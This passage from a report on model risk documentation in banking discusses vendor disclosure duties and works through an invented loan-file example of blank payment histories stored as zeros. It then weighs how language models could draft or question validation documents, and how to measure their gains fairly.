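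This is the strongest evidence that a duty on the user may not produce documentation from the maker. It also suggests that regulators need power over suppliers. The GAO (2025) repeated its 2015 recommendation that Congress consider letting the credit union regulator examine credit unions' technology providers.

Suppliers prefer a narrower duty. Google's *Applying model risk management guidance to artificial intelligence/machine learning-based risk models* (2023) says documentation is sufficient if a bank can use and validate a model and understand its design, theory and logic. It argues that disclosing code is unnecessary and would deter suppliers from sharing their best technology. That is a fair argument about code, because a bank can test a model without seeing its code. Tests are a poorer substitute for information about data. If a vendor had stored blanks as zeros, for example, the bank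 would not learn this from the vendor's scores unless it had the original records.

Google also wants regulators to treat compliance with global standards as presumptive evidence that a model meets the guidance. This could save a lot of duplicated work, but a bank might then file a certificate of compliance and stop asking about the data.

One flaw in the comparison with vendors is that anyone can open a public dataset and count its records, while a bank may see only a score that a vendor calculated. A careful user of a free, well-documented dataset could therefore know more about it than a bank knows about data it pays for.

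### One loan file in two settings

All details in the following example are invented. It uses the loan file described earlier, with 48,000 loans and 2,880 blank payment histories stored as zeros.

In one setting, the bank uses the file for four models, which predict defaults, set interest rates, estimate losses in a recession and choose which late payers to telephone. The credit data team maintains a description of the file, and each developer explains how a model uses it. The validator of the default model asks why so few borrowers have missed payments, learns about the blanks and withholds approval. The validator then searches the model inventory for other models that use the file and finds the other three.

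This works only if the inventory is complete and the four models share one description of the file. A bank with four separate descriptions could correct only one of them, and the developer of the telephone model might never hear about the blanks.

In the other setting, the credit bureau lifts its restriction and the bank publishes the file, with names and addresses removed and a card that does not mention the blanks. In the first year, 500 people download the file. One of them merges it with loans from two other lenders and uploads the result under a new name, with one line about its sources. Then a former analyst tells the bank about the blanks. The bank corrects its file and card the same day, but the 500 copies and the merged dataset still contain the zeros.

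| | Four models inside the bank | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes? | The credit data team describes the file; each developer describes its use | The bank, once; anyone who merges the file may write a new card |
| Who reads? | Four validators, internal auditors and sometimes an examiner | Anyone, or nobody |
| Who updates? | The credit data team and the developers | The bank, for its own page only |
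| Who can block use? | Validators or senior managers; an examiner can press for changes if the potential harm is serious enough | The hosting site can remove the original; each downloader's employer can forbid its use |

A model trained on the zeros would tend to understate the risk of borrowers without payment histories by almost half. Within the bank, one team can correct that error in four models. Once the dataset is published, 20 lenders might make the same error and all charge these borrowers too little interest, and none would notice a problem by comparing itself with the others.

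The bank could recover some control by requiring people to register before downloading the file, so that it could email them about corrections, but the emails would not reach people who had only the merged version.

### Letting language models write the documents

Language models can now do much of the writing in both fields. An AI agent with access to the raw extracts could count the 2,880 blanks, calculate the default rate for those borrowers and draft a clear note in minutes. It could repeat the count whenever the data changed. That would ease the labour problem and part of the integration problem. But the agent could not find out that the bank did not check incomes before 2014 if only branch staff knew this and none of them had written it down.

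Few good measurements exist of how much AI improves documentation, partly because it is easy to make the wrong comparison. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) points out that a bank usually digitises its evidence and adds fixed automated tests when it introduces agents. If the bank then compares the results with manual work, it credits the agents with the gains from all three changes. It may also credit an agent for reporting a fault that a fixed test has already reported.

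Some invented figures show how large the difference could be:

| Method | Hours per model | Planted faults found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual validation | 40 | 5 |
| Digital records and fixed tests | 24 | 8 |
| The same, with an AI agent | 20 | 9 |

The agent saves four more hours and finds one more fault than the fixed tests alone. Comparing it with manual work makes its gains appear to be 20 hours and four faults, because those figures include what the fixed tests had already gained. According to *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, an existing project on AI agents for model risk did not compare its validation agents with fixed tests.

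Banks themselves do not seem to measure much. In ProSight's 2026 survey, generative AI was the most widely used kind of AI, at 75%. Human review was by far the most common check on AI, at 71%, while only 10% tested how often it made things up, and 44% said they did not monitor or test individual uses of AI. These figures cover every use of AI, so the checks on documentation could be better or worse. The 2026 guidance also does not cover a language model that drafts a validation report, even when it covers the model described in the report.

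For public datasets, the main danger is that a tool for writing documentation will reproduce the weaknesses of the documents it draws on. A tool that imitates typical dataset cards would write fluent descriptions but leave out warnings about unsuitable uses, unless its designers prevented this.

Language models also let people produce compliance documents with almost no effort. The stock paragraph about the loan file took ten minutes to write by hand, and a language model can produce fifty versions of it in that time. Length is no longer evidence that someone spent time on a file, and it was never a good sign of quality.

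The work then shifts to the reader. If a developer uses a language model to generate a 60-page file and a validator spends two minutes on each page, one file takes two hours and 30 files take 60 hours. If the useful content of each file would fit on six pages, the validator wastes 54 of those hours. Validators could ask another language model for summaries, but then perhaps nobody would read the full document, and the developer would also have missed the chance to notice problems while writing it.

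It may be more useful to have a language model ask questions. It could compare a draft with the code and the raw extracts, then ask the developer why 38,880 borrowers have a zero when 2,880 of those values were originally blank. A bank could test this by planting faults in several loan files and comparing developers who have only ordinary automated checks with developers who also have a language model. The bank should count the faults people correct, because counting finished pages would favour the language model whatever the pages contained.
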